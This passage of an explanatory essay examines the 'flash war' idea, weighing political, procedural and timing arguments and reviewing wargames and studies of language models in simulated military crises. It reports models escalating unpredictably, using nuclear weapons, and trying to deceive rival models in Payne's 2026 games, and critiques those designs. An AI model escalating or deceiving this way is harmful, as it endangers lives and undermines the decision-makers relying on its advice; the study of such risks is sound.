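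Political leaders decide whether to go to war, even if machines can fight a battle by themselves, and fear of an imminent attack has rarely been enough to make leaders start a war. In a 1995 article that Horowitz and colleagues cite, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three in which one side struck first mainly because it expected the other to attack at any moment.

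Losing a machine also gives leaders less reason to retaliate than losing people. Leys contrasted the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. A better example came after he wrote, in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

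Autonomy might even give states an excuse for restraint, because they could attribute an attack to a machine's error instead of a government's decision. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying politicians, and Russia blames the battery's autonomous targeting system. Turkey demands that its NATO allies respond with force. The United States does not want to fight Russia, so it treats the attack as a possible malfunction and calls for inspections, whether or not it believes Russia's explanation.

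If governments routinely accept the excuse that an attack was a software accident, an aggressor can attack deliberately and blame the software. Leaders who expect this may stop believing claims of an accident even when they are true. Leys also accepted that leaders might hold a weapon's owner responsible whatever the cause, because letting an attack pass could make them look weak.

The number of clashes matters as well as the danger of each one. In another scenario, an American fighter and four autonomous drones patrol islands that China claims. A Chinese drone flies too close, and one of the American drones rams it to protect the pilot. Nobody dies, so neither government has much reason to escalate. But both send more drones, because losing them does little political damage. Leys concluded that autonomous weapons might make such crises "more likely but less dangerous".

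Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could raise or lower the total risk of war. Suppose two countries would have 10 patrol crises in a decade with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The expected number of wars is 0.2. If drones halve the danger of each crisis but triple the number of crises, it rises to 0.3. If they halve the danger but increase the number of crises by only half, it falls to 0.15. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

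The objection is strongest when a clash destroys only machines and leaders can find out what happened. Neither condition holds in Leys's last scenario. An autonomous American aircraft mistakes the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system for a threat and attacks first. Both are destroyed, along with the records that might have shown what happened, and fighting follows. Each side then destroys many of the other's satellites. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but an American robot submarine that has lost contact sinks a Chinese cruiser, and the peace talks collapse.

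This scenario is not a pure flash war, because people still decide to keep fighting. The machines start the conflict and later make it impossible to keep a promise to stop. The political objection is therefore strong against the idea that machines alone could draw two countries into a long war, but much weaker against the idea that a fast clash could leave leaders with a crisis they would not otherwise have had.

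### Whether military procedures already deal with the danger

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, argued that common fears about autonomy assume technology that does not exist or ignore the wider process by which a military uses force. In that process, people plan the mission, decide where the weapon may operate, write the rules of engagement and review the results. Lewis judged the real risk behind these fears to be low.

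He warned against managing the wrong risk, using the oil company BP as his example. Its chief executive made safety a priority in 2007 and introduced rules such as requiring employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

Lewis discussed the fears that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. He gave no heading to escalation between opposing machines, and he measured risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide. His conclusion therefore applies more directly to the claim that one side's weapons may run out of control than to the flash war claim.

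His argument can still be extended to flash war. Planners could keep autonomous weapons away from a rival's, forbid them to return fire, or switch them off when a crisis begins. These measures would prevent many of the imagined clashes, and a government could adopt them without a treaty.

Each military's procedures cover only its own forces. Both sides may follow their rules carefully, and the two sets of rules may still interact badly, as those of the two Amazon sellers did. Procedures also fail within one military, as they did in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Good procedures reduce the number of dangerous encounters, but planners cannot be sure that the remaining encounters are safe without knowing something about the other side's procedures.

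### Whether faster machines give leaders more time

Those who warn about flash war assume that faster machines leave people less time to think. Scharre noted in his 2018 book that machines that find and identify targets but do not fire can instead give leaders more time. Horowitz and colleagues added that machines can save time by transmitting orders quickly.

The following formula, which is not from their paper, shows both effects:

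T = W − D − E

Automation can give leaders more time to think. Suppose a response must come within 20 minutes of the first sign of an attack. If it takes 8 minutes to detect and check the attack and 6 to carry out an order, leaders have 6 minutes to think. If automation cuts detection and checking to 2 minutes and execution to 2 minutes, they have 16.

But the rival can automate too. If its faster forces reduce W to 8 minutes, the leaders have only 4 minutes, even with their own improvements. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argued in a footnote that automation that provides more time when one side uses it may do harm when both sides use it to react at machine speed.

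How leaders use the extra time depends on the information they get from their warning systems. In the false alarm of 1983, the Soviet system displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although its satellites had detected only flashes of light. Horowitz and colleagues thought the officer on duty would have been less likely to trust the system too much if it had reported a "flash", though he would have had to spend time interpreting it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an AI system could present the case that an alarm is false, perhaps by reminding officers to check for a training tape or a scientific rocket, both of which have caused real scares.

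He was much more doubtful about systems that estimate the probability of an attack. There are no records of past surprise nuclear attacks to train or test such a system on. The Soviet Union tried something similar with a computer program called VRYAN, which used intelligence reports to judge whether the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. Soviet intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program then reinforced those fears. Horowitz and colleagues called this a feedback loop. The loop involved people and a computer on only one side, and it took years rather than seconds.

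They also worried that the speed of a conventional war might push leaders to use nuclear weapons. A government that expected to lose within hours, or could no longer tell whether it was losing, might use them early. They left open whether automation would make nuclear war more or less likely overall, but thought the potential risks were large.

### RAND's wargame

Since 2018, researchers have begun to explore these questions with simulations. The best-known early example is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played the governments and commanders on both sides of a future conflict in East Asia, and their forces included autonomous systems.

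The researchers reported that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. They also found that players gave up some control for political reasons, switching systems to autonomous settings to show resolve. This is evidence against the view that commanders will always hold on to control. The researchers suggested that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, partly because allies and enemies may see a robot as a weaker commitment. Leys had made the same argument about Korea.

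The game is closer to the flash war idea than most later studies because it included machines that could act before the players did. But it used no real weapons software, so the machines' behaviour depended on what the players and organisers thought such weapons would do. If the organisers expect autonomous weapons to respond quickly and forcefully, the game will tend to produce escalation. It was also a single exploratory game with no comparison group, so the same players might have escalated just as far with ordinary ships and aircraft.

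Leys had proposed in 2018 to address this by simulating the same crisis with and without autonomous weapons. Only the difference between the two simulations would show what autonomy had added.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the recent experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Interest grew after Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the US Department of Defense was testing five such models on military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, became the standard early study.

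Researchers created eight fictional countries and had a language model make each country's decisions for 14 simulated days. The models could choose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. Some runs began peacefully, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack. A separate model described the consequences of each day's choices. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and scored how far each run escalated.

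All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would do.

The design also differs from a flash war in that the same model controlled all eight countries in each run. The danger Scharre described comes from rival systems whose designers keep them secret from each other.

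In a 2025 benchmark, researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI gave seven models hundreds of foreign policy scenarios. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The risk of escalation might therefore depend on which model a military bought. But each model answered separate questions, and no opponent reacted to its answers.

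*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponent believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender or give way completely.

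The instructions probably contributed to this alarming figure. In one scenario, the opponent plans to overthrow the model's government, and defeat means imprisonment or execution for its leaders. The prompt includes a reminder of the taboo on nuclear weapons, followed by the statement that in the face of national annihilation "all options must be considered". A model that then uses nuclear weapons may be following this strong hint. The experiment shows that such models can escalate under extreme pressure, but not how often they would do so in the much milder crises that usually follow a clash between patrols.

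*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing beyond escalation to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. Trivial changes to a question's wording, punctuation or layout can change a model's answer, so any such benchmark has to deal with them. A military using a model as an adviser would want to know that its advice on a nuclear strike did not depend on such changes.

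The players in these experiments take turns, which is a major limitation because speed is supposed to be what makes a flash war uncontrollable. A turn lasts until the model has answered, however long that takes, so speed has no effect on the outcome. The limit of 20 turns in Payne's scenario restricts the number of decisions, not the time available for each.

The language models in these games also play governments or their advisers rather than weapons. They read a written description of the crisis and choose a policy, while a drone's software may have to decide in a fraction of a second, from noisy sensor data, whether an object is a missile. A model's tendency to escalate is therefore almost no evidence of a drone's error rate.

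The studies are more relevant to decision aids. Rivera's study warned that leaders might come to rely on a model so heavily that they followed its advice with little thought. But nobody in these simulations has to accept or reject the advice, so the simulations do not measure how often people would defer to it. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions.

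### Machines on both sides

In August 2020 DARPA held a contest in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning program then beat an experienced human pilot 5–0. Unlike the language-model games, the contest tested speed and opposing software. But it did not test whether two patrols would start a dogfight by mistake, because the organisers had told every program to fight, as they had in the cyber contest of 2016.

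Both sides in the war in Ukraine have flown huge numbers of drones. Scharre said in the 80,000 Hours interview that most of them were under remote control and did not work together. About 10,000 drones at the front required about 10,000 people to fly them. Some Ukrainian interceptor drones can steer themselves towards a Russian attack drone in the last seconds, but an attack drone on a preset course cannot shoot back. The countries are already at war, so the fighting cannot show whether encounters between drones would start one.

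A direct test would combine features that these examples have separately. Two teams would write the software for rival patrols without seeing each other's work. Each patrol would have orders to protect its own forces and avoid a war. The organisers would add false alarms, broken radio links and human supervisors with realistic reaction times, then repeat the crisis with weapons that needed human approval for every shot.

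Researchers could measure how many further attacks each attack triggered on average, as in the market studies, and how often a supervisor stopped an exchange before anyone died.

Such a test would not settle how presidents would respond to the result, and the teams could only guess at a real rival's secret rules. But it would separate two questions that wargames tend to mix: whether the machines would escalate against each other, and whether people would then choose to continue.

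### How people use the phrase now

Since about 2023, "flash war" has been a common example in writing about catastrophic risks from AI. It usually appears with the 2010 flash crash and a warning that automated retaliation could turn one error into a war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, makes the same comparison and adds that the danger is especially severe if the systems are connected to nuclear arsenals.

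They also write that studies of "military AI systems" found them consistently more aggressive than human strategists, and cite Rivera and colleagues. This overstates the evidence, because Rivera and colleagues tested general-purpose language models, not military systems, and had no human players for comparison. Summaries like this make the case for flash war look better tested than it is, because they treat the behavior of language models role-playing as national leaders as evidence about weapons.

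A second group of writers uses the phrase for wars in which people make the final decisions. *Preventing a flash war*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, covers both AI systems that react to each other and commanders who defer to AI under time pressure. In its example, a system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land connecting Poland and Lithuania, and suggests several responses. The commanders have only minutes to decide, so they may approve one without properly evaluating it.

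Kyle Brown, an American army officer, and his two co-writers propose a battlefield circuit breaker that a treaty would require in every AI-enabled military system. It would calculate an "escalation metric" from factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, the systems would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

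Those who propose the pause admit that war has no central authority like a stock exchange, and that an aggressor might gain by staying just below the limit. They suggest a better metric and some freedom for defenders to respond. But both sides would have to calculate the same number from information that each wants to hide. The pause could also cause a rush, like the magnet effect in China's share markets, because an army that expected a pause would have a reason to seize ground first.

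This wider meaning brings the phrase closer to the systems militaries are adopting now, but it requires different evidence. Researchers need to study the weapons' software to find out whether weapons set each other off, but they need to study people to find out whether hurried officers approve bad advice. The long record of pilots and Patriot crews who trusted their machines too much is directly relevant to that second question.

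The pressure to match a rival's speed, which drives much of the flash war argument, is much weaker in nuclear command. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he would like all the nuclear powers to agree to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the United States and China have done. Checking compliance would be as hard as it is for autonomous weapons, but he thought this mattered less than in other arms agreements, since the United States would not want to automate a nuclear launch just because a rival had, and so would lose nothing by keeping its promise.

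Scharre still uses the phrase, though his forecast is slower than it suggests. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), which announced the interview, says that "we are hurtling toward a 'battlefield singularity'". In the interview he put something like that 30 or 40 years away, mainly because militaries take a long time to change how they fight. He expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years and small swarms within 15 to 20. He thought an exchange of missiles might last several hours, and even a very fast ground invasion would take days. As in his book, he made an exception for cyberspace, where he expected attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner and thought a conflict could unfold in minutes.
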